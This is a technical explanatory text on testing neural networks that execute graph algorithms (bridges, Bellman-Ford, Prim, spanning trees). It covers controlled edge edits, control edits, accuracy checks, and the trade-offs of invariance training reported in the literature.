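An edge is a bridge if removing it would disconnect the graph, and a vertex is an articulation point if removing it would. The example graph has neither. Removing bd leaves cd as the only edge to d, so cd becomes a bridge and c becomes an articulation point, while all other labels stay the same.

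Tarjan (1972), in *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms*, showed how to use depth-first search to find, in time proportional to the graph's size, the parts of a graph that contain no articulation point. As the University of Illinois' *More Tricks with DFS and BFS* explains, each vertex gets a number when the search first enters it, along with a "low" value that falls when the search finds an edge back to an earlier vertex. After edge bd is removed, the search enters c as number 2 and d as number 4. No edge leads back from d except the one the search arrived by, so d's low value stays at 4. Because 4 is greater than c's number, cd is a bridge.

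An edge is a bridge exactly when it lies on no cycle, so adding or removing an edge can change which other edges are bridges by creating or breaking cycles. Removing an edge e turns another edge f into a bridge if f was on at least one cycle and every such cycle also contained e. Adding an edge between u and v in a connected graph creates no bridges, and every bridge on a path between u and v stops being one.

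A vertex x is an articulation point if deleting it disconnects the graph. Removing the edge uv makes x an articulation point if deleting x alone would leave the graph connected, but deleting both x and uv disconnects it. Adding uv stops x from being an articulation point if deleting x had left exactly two components, with u in one and v in the other.

If the graph is connected both with and without the edited edge, the edge's two endpoints keep their articulation labels. Deleting either endpoint also deletes the edge, so the remaining graph is the same in both cases. This is useful for studying a network because any label that changes belongs to a vertex whose own edges stay the same. For example, removing bd makes c an articulation point without changing any of c's edges, so a network that passes messages only along edges can detect the change only from what other vertices send to c.

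The following table gives the effect of all ten edits, derived from the exact algorithms with the order s, a, b, c, d.

| Edit | Breadth-first predecessors that change | Depth-first predecessors that change | New bridges | New articulation points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove sa | a: s to c; c: a to b | a: s to c; b: c to s; c: a to b; d: b to c | ac, sb | b, c |
| remove sb | b: s to c; d: b to c | none | sa, ac | a, c |
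| remove ac | c: a to b | b: c to s; c: a to b; d: b to c | sa, sb | s, b |
| remove bc | none | b: c to d; d: b to c | none | none |
| remove cd | none | none | bd | b |
| remove bd | d: b to c | d: b to c | cd | c |
| add sc | c: a to s | none | none | none |
| add sd | d: b to s | none | none | none |
| add ab | none | b: c to a; c: a to b; d: b to c | none | none |
| add ad | d: b to a | none | none | none |

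Every task has edits that change its answer and others that can serve as controls. Removing edge bc is a control for the bridges task that changes no bridge or articulation label but changes the depth-first search the algorithm uses to find them.

Edits that create a bridge are hard to find in dense graphs. The easiest way to create one is to remove an edge from a vertex that has two, but with 16 vertices and an edge probability of 0.5, only about one graph in twenty contains such a vertex. He and colleagues, who suggest changing the graph's structure for these two tasks, use a much lower edge probability, about 0.17 at this size. A graph then has about four such vertices on average.

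### Representing a missing edge

In the benchmark's dense networks, the messages in the two runs always match. On weighted tasks, however, a missing edge has weight 0 as well as a flag. Lowering an edge's weight therefore makes a shortest path more likely to use it until the weight reaches exactly 0, when the edge disappears. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) avoids very small weights for this reason, since a network can behave unpredictably near 0. A program that finds a threshold by setting an edge's weight to 0 needs to use a tiny positive weight instead if it reads 0 as "no edge".

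Sparse implementations store a list of edges, usually with one entry for each direction. Removing edge bd deletes two entries and moves the later ones up, so the seventh message may belong to different edges in the two runs. Matching messages by their end vertices solves this for the edges that remain, but the messages along bd have no counterpart in the run without that edge.

The outputs have the same problem. In the sparse benchmark of Minder and colleagues, a vertex's predecessor must be one of its neighbours, so adding the edge sd makes s a third candidate for d, alongside b and c. The candidates' probabilities add up to 1, so those of b and c fall even if their raw scores stay the same. Also, s has a score at d only in the graph that contains sd. The effect of removing sb is easier to measure, because d's candidates are b and c in both graphs.

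The mismatch can spread in pointer graph networks, which Veličković and colleagues include among their baselines. These networks pass messages only along edges that appear in the inputs or hints, so an edit that changes a predicted hint can also change which nodes exchange messages elsewhere in the graph.

The simplest remedy is to copy only vertex states, since both graphs have the same vertices. This needs no change to the network, but it can't show which edge carried a difference. Also, if the edited edge is present in the run that receives the copy, it still carries messages and can undo the patch. Suppose an exact breadth-first search runs on the original graph, and after round one an experimenter replaces b's state with its state from the graph without edge sb, where the search has not yet reached b. In round two, s reaches b again through sb, so the final predecessors are the same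 as without the patch.

For weighted tasks, an experimenter can keep the edge in both graphs and make it too heavy to use. Very large weights take the network outside its training range. Mirjanić and colleagues found that a simplified network got every path wrong when its predicted distance was above 1.5, although a stronger network handled long distances well. But the weight only has to exceed the edge's threshold. For edge sb on the shortest-path task, that threshold is 9, or 0.9 after dividing all the weights by ten, so a weight of 0.95 is heavy enough and stays within the training range.

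However, a heavy edge and a missing edge can produce different intermediate steps even when the final predecessors are the same. With the edge at weight 9.5, Bellman-Ford gives b a distance of 9.5 in round one, but without the edge, b has no distance until round three. Making an edge heavy also can't substitute for removing it in search or connectivity tasks, which ignore edge weights.

The third remedy is to keep a slot for the edge in both lists and block its messages in the graph where it is absent. In a network that takes a maximum over messages, setting every entry of the blocked message to minus infinity ensures that it is never selected. All the messages then match across the two graphs, and the exact algorithm's intermediate steps stay correct. This takes extra programming, because the mask also has to cover the predecessor options and any count of neighbours. Masking the edge should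 give the same outputs as deleting it, so running the network both ways makes mistakes easy to catch.

Masking is usually worth that effort in sparse networks. Dense networks don't need it, and it could do harm, because they were trained with messages passing between all vertices, including those not joined by an edge. There, the experimenter should change only the flag and, on weighted tasks, the weight.

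## Predicting which vertices and steps an edit disturbs

The thresholds show only whether an edit changes the final answer. Before examining the network's internals, an experimenter can find where in the graph, and at which step, the two computations start to differ by running the exact algorithm on the original and edited graphs, recording every vertex's value after every step, and comparing the two records.

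The benchmark's hints are already such a record. Its creators, Veličković and colleagues, tried to compress the hints so that one round of message passing is enough to predict each set from the previous one. Each row of the record then corresponds to one step of the network.

### Bellman-Ford side by side

This table gives the Bellman-Ford distances with sb at 5 and at 2.5, derived from the exact algorithm.

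| After step | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in both | 5 or 2.5 | not reached | not reached |
| 2 | 2 in both | 5 or 2.5 | 6 or 5.5 | 11 or 8.5 |
| 3 | 2 in both | 5 or 2.5 | 6 or 5.5 | 7 or 6.5 |

After step 1, only b is affected. After steps 2 and 3, b, c and d are affected, while a never differs. The predecessors differ only at c, from step 2 onward.

The gap at d shrinks from 2.5 after step 2 to 0.5 after step 3. After step 2, the route to d runs through sb in both graphs, so the gap is the full change in sb. After step 3, the route runs through c in both graphs, so d has the same gap as c. If a network's predicted distances follow the algorithm, its gap at d should shrink too.

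A network can't take infinity as an input, so the infinite starting values need a finite replacement. In their 2019 study, Veličković and colleagues used the length of the longest shortest path in the graph, plus one. That is 8 in the original example graph and 7.5 in the edited one, so the edit would change the input at every vertex except s. Using 1,000 for every graph, as He and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

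### One edge per step

Suppose the edited edge joins u and v, and let $D_t$ be the set of vertices whose values differ after step t. Both runs start with the same values, so $D_0$ is empty. A vertex's new value depends only on its own old value, its neighbours' old values and the weights of its edges. It can therefore differ only if the edited edge is one of its own, or if it or a neighbour already differed:

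$$D_t \subseteq \{u,v\} \cup D_{t-1} \cup N(D_{t-1})$$

where $N(D_{t-1})$ contains all the neighbours of vertices in $D_{t-1}$. After step t, every affected vertex is therefore at most t − 1 edges from u or v.

The same argument applies to the states of a network that passes messages only along edges. *RIPPLE++* (Naman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to update a network's results quickly when a large graph changes. The limit does not hold for networks with graph normalisation, which rescales each state using values from the whole graph and so spreads a difference everywhere at once. *InkStream* (Wu, Li and Mitra, 2023) excludes these networks.

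Bellman-Ford has a tighter bound, because an edge's weight has no effect until the search from s reaches the edge. The distance after step t is the length of the shortest route with at most t edges. Write $h(x,y)$ for the smallest number of edges between x and y. The value at x can differ after step t only if

$$t \ge \min\big(h(s,u) + 1 + h(v,x),\; h(s,v) + 1 + h(u,x)\big)$$

An edit to cd can change the algorithm's value at d no earlier than step 3, because a route through c needs two edges to reach c and one more to reach d. A network's states at c and d could still differ from step 1, because the messages along cd already contain the new weight.

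Both bounds are upper limits, and the real spread is often much smaller. When a vertex takes the minimum or maximum of its messages, a change in a message that isn't selected has no effect. Wu and colleagues changed 100 edges in each of two real graphs and found that, on average, 3% of the vertices within reach of the changes were affected.

The bounds also exclude less in dense graphs. Naman and colleagues found that, in three-layer networks, a single update affected 0.06% of the vertices in a graph with about 7 edges per vertex, but 0.7% in one with about 50. In the benchmark's random graphs with an edge probability of 0.5, most pairs of vertices are at most two edges apart, so the first bound excludes almost nothing from step 3 onward. The exact record still shows which differences the algorithm needs.

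### Why Prim's steps stop matching

Prim's algorithm adds only one vertex per step, and an edit can change which one.

| Step | Vertex added, sb = 5 | Vertex added, sb = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, from s | a, from s |
| 2 | c, from a | b, from s |
| 3 | d, from c | c, from b |
| 4 | b, from c | d, from c |

The two trees differ by one swapped edge, but three of the four steps differ. For example, d has the same predecessor in both trees but enters one step later in the edited graph. A comparison after step 3 would therefore show a difference at d caused only by this delay.

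The one-edge-per-step bound doesn't hold for Prim's algorithm either, because each step compares all the edges that leave the tree. In a larger graph, a lighter edge sb could make b enter the tree in place of a distant vertex, and that vertex's status would differ immediately.

Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) note in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* that a conventional sequential algorithm can read any part of memory at any step, while a vertex in a graph network receives information only from its neighbours. They suggest that networks for such algorithms may therefore need messages between all pairs of vertices. The 2019 network instead made Prim's comparison in its output, by scoring every vertex outside the tree and choosing the one with the highest score. If that choice becomes part of the next step's input, a difference can reach distant parts of the graph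 without passing along its edges.

The network may add vertices in a different order from Prim's algorithm even without an edit. On graphs of 100 vertices, the version of the 2019 network that takes a maximum chose the correct next vertex only 41.4% of the time, but got 90.0% of the tree's predecessors right. The exact record may therefore be wrong about the step at which the network adds a vertex.

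Dijkstra's algorithm also processes one vertex per step, always the remaining vertex closest to s. The order is a, b, c, d whether sb is 5 or 2.5, so the step numbers still match. The distance to c first differs when Dijkstra processes b, after a, whereas Bellman-Ford handles both routes to c in the same step. This difference in timing can help tell the two algorithms apart. Larger edits can also change Dijkstra's order. For example, if sb is 1, b comes before a.

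### Matching steps, events or final states

Comparing states by step number works well for Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search as long as both runs have the same number of steps, but an edit can change that number. If the weight of cd rises to 5.5, Bellman-Ford finds the final distance to d in step 2 and stops a round earlier. The benchmark's standard networks take their number of steps from the hints, so they would stop earlier too.

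Giving both runs the larger number of steps solves this for the exact algorithm, because further iterations don't change an answer once the algorithm has found it (Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*). A trained network may be less stable. Engelmayer and colleagues note that running one for many iterations can degrade its behaviour, so it is worth checking that the extra step doesn't change the network's output.

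For Prim, an experimenter can match states by event. Vertex c enters the tree in step 2 in the original graph and in step 3 in the edited graph, so the experimenter would compare its states after those steps. Other differences remain, because b is already in the tree when c enters in the edited graph but not in the original, and a state may also contain information about how many steps have passed.

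Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar problem when training one network to match the intermediate states of another that took a different number of steps. Their rule pairs the two first states and the two last states, and keeps the matches in between in order. Under that rule, the two Prim runs could be matched on when a, c and d enter the tree, but not on when b does, because b enters after c in one graph and before it in the other. A comparison of Prim runs therefore has to match events separately for each vertex.

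It is easier to choose an edit that keeps the order the same. Lowering bd to 2.5 leaves Prim's order as a, c, d, b and changes only the last step, where b joins the tree from d instead of c.

Comparing only the final states works for every algorithm, but it doesn't show when a difference arose. For some networks, though, there is no good alternative. Georgiev and colleagues' network, for example, has no fixed sequence of steps to match with the algorithm's. It uses a numerical solver to search for states that another round of message passing would leave unchanged. *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) describes a network of the same kind and warns that one step of the solver need not correspond to one iteration of the algorithm.

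### Choosing among valid edits

Many edits change the answer, and the exact record helps us choose among them. The table below, derived from exact Bellman-Ford, lists the vertices whose distances differ after each step. The last column gives the number of edges from the nearer end of the edited edge to the vertex whose final predecessor changes.

| Edit | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Changed predecessor | Edges away |
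|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sa to 6 | a | a, c | a, c, d | c, from step 2 | 1 |
| sb to 2.5 | b | b, c, d | b, c, d | c, from step 2 | 1 |
| sb to 9.5 | b | b, d | b | b, from step 3 | 0 |
| ac to 8 | none | c | c, d | c, from step 2 | 0 |
| cd to 5.5 | none | none | d | d, from step 3 | 0 |
| bd to 1.5 | none | d | d | d, from step 3 | 0 |
| sa to 3 | a | a, c | a, c, d | none | – |
| bd to 4 | none | d | none | none | – |

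An edit that affects few vertices leaves fewer places to search inside the network. Raising sa to 6 is especially convenient because the difference reaches one new vertex per step, b never differs, and the choice at c has the same margin in both graphs. An edit that affects many vertices is a broader test of whether the network updates a whole region correctly.

The number of vertices whose final distances change is easy to predict when an edge gets heavier. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Shortest Path Algorithms for Hypergraphs*, explain that raising an edge's weight can affect only the vertices below it in the shortest-path tree. If there are no ties, all of their distances increase. This rule doesn't cover temporary differences, such as the one at d after step 2 when sb rises to 9.5.

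If an edit first changes the algorithm's exact values at an early step, there are more steps in which to follow the difference, and the network has had less time to make mistakes. On graphs of 1,500 vertices, the 2019 network got 74.9% of shortest-path predecessors right on average over all steps, but 67.7% after the last one. If the first change comes late, the exact values are identical for many steps before it, and those steps serve as a control. Any difference in the network's states during them must come from the new weight itself, since the algorithm hasn't used it yet.

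An edit is useful only if it affects the algorithm by the network's last step. The shortest-path network from He and colleagues has two layers, which correspond to two steps of Bellman-Ford, so raising cd to 5.5 would be useless there because its effect comes later.

To find edits that first change a given step, an experimenter can adapt a procedure that Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) outline in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*. To get pairs of inputs for which an algorithm takes the same next step, they suggested changing a graph at random, running the algorithm, and keeping the graph only if that step stays the same. They considered this too computationally demanding for their training, but it takes little computation for one-edge edits on small graphs. A single run on each edited graph is enough to find the first step that differs from the original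 run.

**Distance from the edit to the answer.** An edit is more useful for tracing if it changes a predecessor away from the edited edge, because the decoder can't read the new weight directly there. In the example graph, a weight change never alters a predecessor more than one edge away. Longer distances need larger, sparser graphs, such as grids.

Distant edits are harder for the network, however. On graphs of 100 vertices, the 2019 network got 97.8% of final shortest-path predecessors right on trees but only 83.8% on grids. Veličković and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the long chains of decisions in grids, where an early mistake can lead to later ones. It is sensible to start with an edit that changes an answer one edge away, in the middle of the run, and to add more distant edits if the network handles those.

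### Edits that change the steps but not the answer

Lowering bd to 4 changes the distance to d after step 2 from 11 to 9, but after step 3 the distance is 7 in both graphs, and the final distances and predecessors are all the same. This edit tests whether the network computes the intermediate value. If it follows Bellman-Ford, its predicted distances for d should differ between the graphs after step 2 and agree after step 3. The edit is also a useful control for patching, since copying d's state after step 2 shouldn't change the final answer.

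Raising sa to 3 changes final distances but no predecessors. Comparing this edit with setting sa to 6 helps separate the parts of a state that hold distances from those that affect the choice of predecessor.

In Prim's algorithm, raising the weight of edge cd to 3.5 changes the order in which vertices join the tree from a, c, d, b to a, c, b, d, but the final tree stays the same. Differences under this edit therefore reflect the new weight or the new order, not a different tree.

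Networks may react to changes that the algorithm ignores. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained networks to represent a step the same way when irrelevant parts of the input changed. On the benchmark's test graphs, this raised the score on Floyd-Warshall, which finds shortest paths between all pairs of vertices, from 46.5% to 72.2%. It did not improve the score on Bellman-Ford, where the ordinary network already scored 96.7%. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes may therefore be a larger problem on tasks where networks perform poorly, and control edits matter most there.

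## Checking that the network handles both graphs

The exact record describes what a correct network should compute. If the network gets either graph wrong, the difference between its two runs may come from that mistake rather than from the edit. A pair is therefore usable only if the network gives the right answer on both graphs wherever the right answers differ.

For the edit that lowers sb from 5 to 2.5, the vertex to check is c, whose predecessor should change from a in the original graph to b in the edited one. If the network gives a for both graphs, patching has no difference in output to recover. An overall score can hide this failure, because a network that repeats its old answer still gets the predecessors of a, b and d right. In a graph of 64 vertices, missing the only changed predecessor lowers the score by less than two percentage points.

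### Vertex accuracy and whole-graph accuracy

Most published scores are vertex accuracy, the share of individual predictions that are correct. Whole-graph accuracy is the share of graphs in which every prediction is correct, and it can be far lower. In *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out that one wrong predecessor can make all the paths in a shortest-path answer infinitely long. They retrained the network of Ibarz and colleagues five times and tested it on 100 graphs of 64 vertices.

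| Task | Every prediction matches the benchmark's label | Answer is correct under some vertex order | Estimate from vertex accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 87.4% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first search | 0.0% | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4% | 12.4% | 14.2% |
| Prim | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

The estimate in the last column is the vertex accuracy raised to the power of the number of vertices, which would be exact if errors were independent. Ibarz and colleagues reported a vertex accuracy of 97.4% for Bellman-Ford. At that accuracy, the same formula gives an estimate that every vertex is correct in about 19% of 64-vertex graphs and about 66% of 16-vertex graphs.

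Other networks did better. Schutz and colleagues' method, GNARL, trains a network to build the answer one choice at a time. The network solved all the graphs for both searches, 93.6% for Bellman-Ford and 59.0% for Prim. The last two figures count graphs on which it reached a correct answer at some point, because the program ends those runs as soon as the answer is correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network scored 100% on both searches and on Prim.

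Requiring fully correct answers would mean discarding at least seven in eight Bellman-Ford pairs for the network in the table. A looser rule keeps more pairs by requiring correct predictions only at each vertex whose answer changes and at the vertices on the competing routes to it, which for c are a and b. For the two searches, the check should accept any valid predecessor, since the network may have broken a tie differently. Both rules favour pairs that are easier for the network, so the experimenter should report how many pairs failed.

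### Margins and weight ranges

Changed vertices are harder than average, because an edit often leaves the new answer only slightly better than the old one. In 2023, Mirjanić and colleagues found that networks' errors on Bellman-Ford occur when two routes have similar lengths. In one graph of ten vertices, all the predictions were right until the last step, when the network wrongly changed the predecessors of three vertices. At each of these vertices, the two routes' predicted lengths were between 1.4 and 1.8 and differed by only 0.04 to 0.09.

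Nearly all the wrong final predictions had been right at an earlier step, so decoding after every step shows when the predictions for a pair become wrong.

Mirjanić and colleagues suspected that the cause was combining messages by taking their maximum. In training, the maximum passes corrections back only through the largest message, so the network learns little about messages that are almost as large. They replaced the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average in which the largest values dominate. In the network of Ibarz and colleagues, this raised accuracy on Bellman-Ford only from 98.7% to 98.8%.

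They also traced their simplified network's trouble with long distances to its training graphs, which had an edge probability of 0.5. When they lowered the probability to 0.25, routes became longer and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling the weights down restored the accuracy.

More recent evidence suggests that small margins don't cause errors in every network. In November 2026, Dong and Qin reported on graph transformers that predict spanning trees. They examined the one-third of their weight edits that ended closest below the threshold. On graphs that the transformers had solved completely, at least 99.0% of these edits changed a prediction that should have changed. However, Dong and Qin drew the new weights evenly between zero and the threshold. For a threshold of 5, the closest third would reach down to about 3.3, so many of these margins weren't small. The spanning-tree task also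 involves comparing single weights, which the network receives as inputs, while the length of a route is a sum that it has to compute.

Narrow margins are still worth avoiding on the path task. With the example graph's weights divided by ten, lowering sb to 0.25 results in two routes to c, with lengths 0.55 and 0.6. That margin of 0.05 is as small as those in the three errors above. The matched edit, which lowers sb to 0.1, keeps the original margin of 0.2.

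Distances, as well as weights, need to stay in range. The final distances in the scaled example graph are at most 0.7, but d has a temporary distance of 1.1 after step 2. In the simplified network, errors became steadily more common once the predicted distance passed 0.75. Dividing the weights by 20 would lower d's temporary distance to 0.55, but it would also halve every margin and reduce the weight of cd to 0.05, close to the zero that stands for a missing edge. The best compromise depends on the network, and an experimenter can find it by grouping ordinary test graphs by margin and by distance, measuring accuracy in each group, and choosing pairs from the groups where errors are rare.

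### Edits that should change nothing

A network can pass this check and still change its answers when it shouldn't. Several controls test for that, and a changed prediction means something different in each control.

**Moving a weight within its tolerance.** Raising bc from 3 to 3.5 leaves every exact Bellman-Ford value the same at every step and widens the margin at c from 2 to 2.5. If the prediction changes, a narrower margin can't be the reason, so the network must be using the weight in some way that the algorithm doesn't. Lowering bc to 2 is a harder test, because the route to c through b is then only 1 longer than the shortest route. If the prediction changes in this test, it suggests that the network switches routes at the wrong weight.

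**Scaling all the weights.** Multiplying every weight by the same positive number λ multiplies every distance by λ and leaves the predecessors unchanged. If a predicted predecessor changes, the network depends on the absolute size of the weights. Mirjanić and colleagues used values of λ between 0.5 and 1. Values above 1 could push weights above the training range, and values much smaller than 0.5 would bring them close to zero.

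Adding a constant to every weight is not a safe control for shortest paths, because it adds more to routes with more edges. In the example graph, adding 5 to every weight makes the three-edge route to d longer than the two-edge route (22 against 21), so d's predecessor changes from c to b. The spanning tree stays the same, since it depends only on the order of the weights.

**Johnson reweighting.** This control comes from Johnson's algorithm, which uses it to remove negative weights before running Dijkstra's algorithm. It gives each vertex v an arbitrary number $h(v)$ and changes the weight of the edge from u to v to

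$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Along a route, each vertex in the middle contributes its number once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends matter:

$$\hat{d}(s,x) = d(s,x) + h(s) - h(x)$$

All routes from s to x change by the same amount, so x keeps its predecessor. This also holds after every step of Bellman-Ford.

In the example graph, let $h(b)$ be 2 and the other numbers zero. The weight from s to b falls from 5 to 3 and the weight from b to c rises from 3 to 5, so the route to c through b still has length 8. The edge from b to c used to be lighter than the edge from a to c, and now it is heavier. A network that chose the lightest incoming edge would therefore switch its prediction from b to a. Scaling can't expose such a network because it would leave the prediction unchanged.

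The formula gives the two directions of an edge different weights, such as 5 and 1 for the edge between b and c in the example. The control therefore needs a network that reads a separate weight for each direction, and it doesn't apply to spanning trees. If the network trained only on undirected graphs, its prediction may also change because the input differs from its training data. To keep the new weights between 0 and 1, Mirjanić and colleagues drew the original weights from a narrower range. If the original weights are between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the numbers $h$ can be anywhere between 0 and 0.25.

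Scaling and Johnson reweighting change the distances in a graph, so the network's states should change even though its predictions shouldn't. Mirjanić and colleagues found that the states of graphs related by Johnson reweighting form a cluster that stretches mainly in one direction. Adding noise along that direction lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 88.6%, while noise in a random direction lowered it only to 93.2%. Removing the direction from the states lowered accuracy to 63.5%. The network therefore uses this direction, and an experimenter shouldn't dismiss movement along it as noise.

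Adding a subgraph that is disconnected from the original graph can't affect the original's shortest paths or the tree that Prim's algorithm grows from s. Bevilacqua and colleagues built their training method, Hint-ReLIC, on this kind of change. They gave the new vertices larger position values than the old ones so that ties would break the same way. The training also rewards the network for keeping its representations of different intermediate results apart.

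For algorithms based on depth-first search, the new vertices connect to the vertex that the search is entering at a chosen step, so the run stays identical up to that step. On larger test graphs, the method raised the score for articulation points from 88.9% to 98.5% and the score for bridges from 93.8% to 99.3%. It made almost no difference for Prim's algorithm (88.0% against 87.6%).

In a network that passes messages only along edges, no message can travel from a disconnected subgraph to the original vertices. If adding such a subgraph changes a prediction, the likely cause is a component that all the vertices share, such as graph normalisation, or a programming error. In a fully connected network, a changed prediction means that messages from unrelated vertices affect the answer.

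### Three edits with proven effects

A network could pass all these controls by ignoring every change to its input. Dong and Qin therefore combined an edit that should change nothing with two that should change the answer. They worked mainly with spanning trees, where they could prove the effect of each edit:

- **Bridge graft.** This edit attaches a connected subgraph through one new edge. No cycle contains that edge, so every original edge stays inside or outside the tree as before.
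- **Two-edge attachment.** This edit connects a subgraph at two different vertices, which creates a cycle through old and new edges. The program redraws the pair until a separate run of Kruskal's algorithm confirms that an original edge has changed its label. Dong and Qin prove that exactly one original edge then leaves the tree, the heaviest on the cycle.
- **Weight edit.** This edit lowers an edge outside the tree below its threshold, so that it replaces one tree edge.

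We can show the difference on the example graph by adding two vertices x and y, joined by an edge of weight 1. Connecting x to s with an edge of weight 0.5 is a bridge graft and changes no original label. Connecting y to b as well, with an edge of weight 0.8, closes a cycle through s, x, y, b, c and a. The heaviest edge on this cycle is ac, so ac is no longer in the minimum spanning tree.

The main network was a graph transformer from *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (Stoll, Müller and Morris, 2025). In each layer of a transformer, every vertex can receive information from every other vertex. The task adapts the CLRS benchmark but provides no hints. Dong and Qin trained this 16-layer network on a million graphs of 16 vertices, with about 25 edges each and weights between 0 and 10. On graphs of 64 vertices, its accuracy was within the published range.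 They also tested a transformer that uses the shortest-path distance between vertices, a message-passing network of the same depth and width, and a transformer trained on 64-vertex graphs.

A bridge graft counted as a violation if it changed the prediction for any original edge. An answer-changing edit counted as a response if it changed the prediction for at least one edge whose correct label had changed. The new prediction doesn't have to be correct, so a usability check for patching is stricter.

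Without special training, the transformer was unstable on large graphs. Attaching a 64-vertex subgraph to a 64-vertex graph caused a violation on 53.3–65.9% of the graphs that the transformer had solved completely, depending on the training run. The connecting edge made little difference. In one run, violations occurred in 75.7% of all pairs with the edge and 75.8% without it.

Much of this instability came from graph size. When the original graph and the attachment together had 16 vertices, violations fell to 0.26–0.45% of solved graphs. The transformer trained on 64-vertex graphs had violations on 16.1% of the 64-vertex graphs it solved.

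The message-passing network behaved as expected from its design. In tests on 16-vertex graphs with an added 16-vertex subgraph, it had no violations on 9,090 solved graphs when the subgraph was disconnected from the original graph. When a bridge connected the two, allowing messages to pass between them, it had violations on 6.1%.

### The hidden cost of invariance training

Invariance training teaches a network to keep its predictions the same when an edit shouldn't change the answer. Dong and Qin trained new networks with bridge grafts. Some were trained on correct labels for both the original and the enlarged graph, with or without a penalty for predictions that differed between the two. Others had labels only for the original graph, plus either the same penalty or a contrastive loss modelled on Hint-ReLIC. None of the training data included an attachment that changed the answer.

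This table gives average results from three training runs, for 16-vertex graphs with 16-vertex attachments. The strong version of each penalty or loss has ten times the weight of the weak one.

| Network and training | Violations under bridge grafts | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Transformer, labels for both graphs | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
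| Transformer, labels for both and strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Transformer, strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Transformer, weak contrastive loss | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Transformer, strong contrastive loss | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |
| Message passing, standard | 8.30% | 82.5% | 97.7% |
| Message passing, labels for both and strong penalty | 7.26% | 64.4% | 95.1% |

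In the transformers, every kind of invariance training reduced violations from 2.91% of pairs to 0.52–2.02% and barely changed accuracy on unedited graphs. But the response to two-edge attachments fell from 97.6% to 66.0–79.0%. On solved graphs, a missing response means that the network kept a tree edge it should have removed. The drop was consistent across runs. Of 1,000 two-edge pairs, 179 to 354 got a response only from the standard network, and at most 16 got one only from the network with invariance training.

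A test with weight edits alone would have missed this, because the response to them stayed near 99.5% in every version of the transformer. Dong and Qin also calculated how often a network was both stable under the bridge graft and correct on the weight edit. This combined score rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%, so the training would have looked like a pure gain.

The likely reason is that every subgraph attached during training was harmless. A network could satisfy the training objective by responding less to any attached material, and a weight edit attaches nothing. Dong and Qin did not look inside the networks to confirm this. Their two answer-changing edits also differ in other ways, because the two-edge attachments used connecting edges with weights below 1 and came from a separate sample of graphs. The choice of test changed the verdict, but the results do not show which of these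 differences was responsible.

On 64-vertex graphs, invariance training lowered accuracy on ordinary tests, and the response to weight edits fell from 95.3% to between 84.0% and 89.8%.

Anyone who plans to patch a network should therefore find out how it was trained. If the training included harmless additions, the checks need additions that change the answer, and these can be one-edge edits. In the graph with x and y, for example, the experimenter can start with the subgraph attached only at s and then add the edge from y to b. This edit involves the attached subgraph and changes the answer by removing ac from the tree.

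### Running each block separately

The task itself may force a choice between stability and responsiveness. To test this, Dong and Qin split each graph into biconnected blocks, the largest pieces that stay connected when any one vertex is deleted. Whether an edge belongs to the minimum spanning tree depends only on its own block, because every cycle lies within one block. They ran the trained network on each block separately and put bridges into the tree automatically. A bridge graft adds new blocks but does not change the old ones, so the network receives the same input for them as before.

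This removed all of the standard transformer's violations. Its response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%, compared with 97.6% for ordinary runs, and its response to weight edits stayed at 99.5%. A network can therefore be both stable and responsive on this task. The networks trained for invariance also lost their remaining violations but regained only a small part of their missing response, so most of the damage was in their learned parameters.

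Restricting the transformer's internal connections worked less well. On 64-vertex graphs, letting vertices exchange information only within a block cut violations from 75.7% to 11.1% of pairs. Some violations remained because a vertex in two blocks has a single state, which can carry information between them. When the graph and the attachment had eight vertices each, the same restriction raised violations from 0.87% to 2.02%. Blocking a connection that a network used in training can disturb its computation, and so can intervening on its states.

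The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from small graphs. The 64-vertex graphs were almost always a single block, while in the 16-vertex graphs the largest block contained 83.5% of the vertices on average.

For shortest paths, the blocks aren't fully independent, and the program has to pass one distance from block to block at each shared vertex. Dong and Qin trained separate networks for this on 24-vertex graphs. The ordinary network had violations on about 6.5% of solved graphs, and the blockwise one had none. When an attachment changed the answer, the blockwise network responded in 93.6–98.0% of cases but got all the new predecessors right in only 86.8–94.7%.

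### Earlier adversarial tests

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, had already tested neural solvers on two hard problems using edits whose correct answers they knew. In satisfiability, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If a known solution still makes the formula true after an edit, the answer is still yes. In the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They added a city between two neighbours on the best route, in a position where any other detour to it would be longer. This changes the best route, but they know the new one without solving the problem again.

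Changing 0.2% of a formula's terms made NeuroSAT, a satisfiability network, miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas when the edits were chosen to increase its error the most. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect. Dong and Qin drew their edits at random, so their violation rates are averages, and a deliberate search might find more failures.

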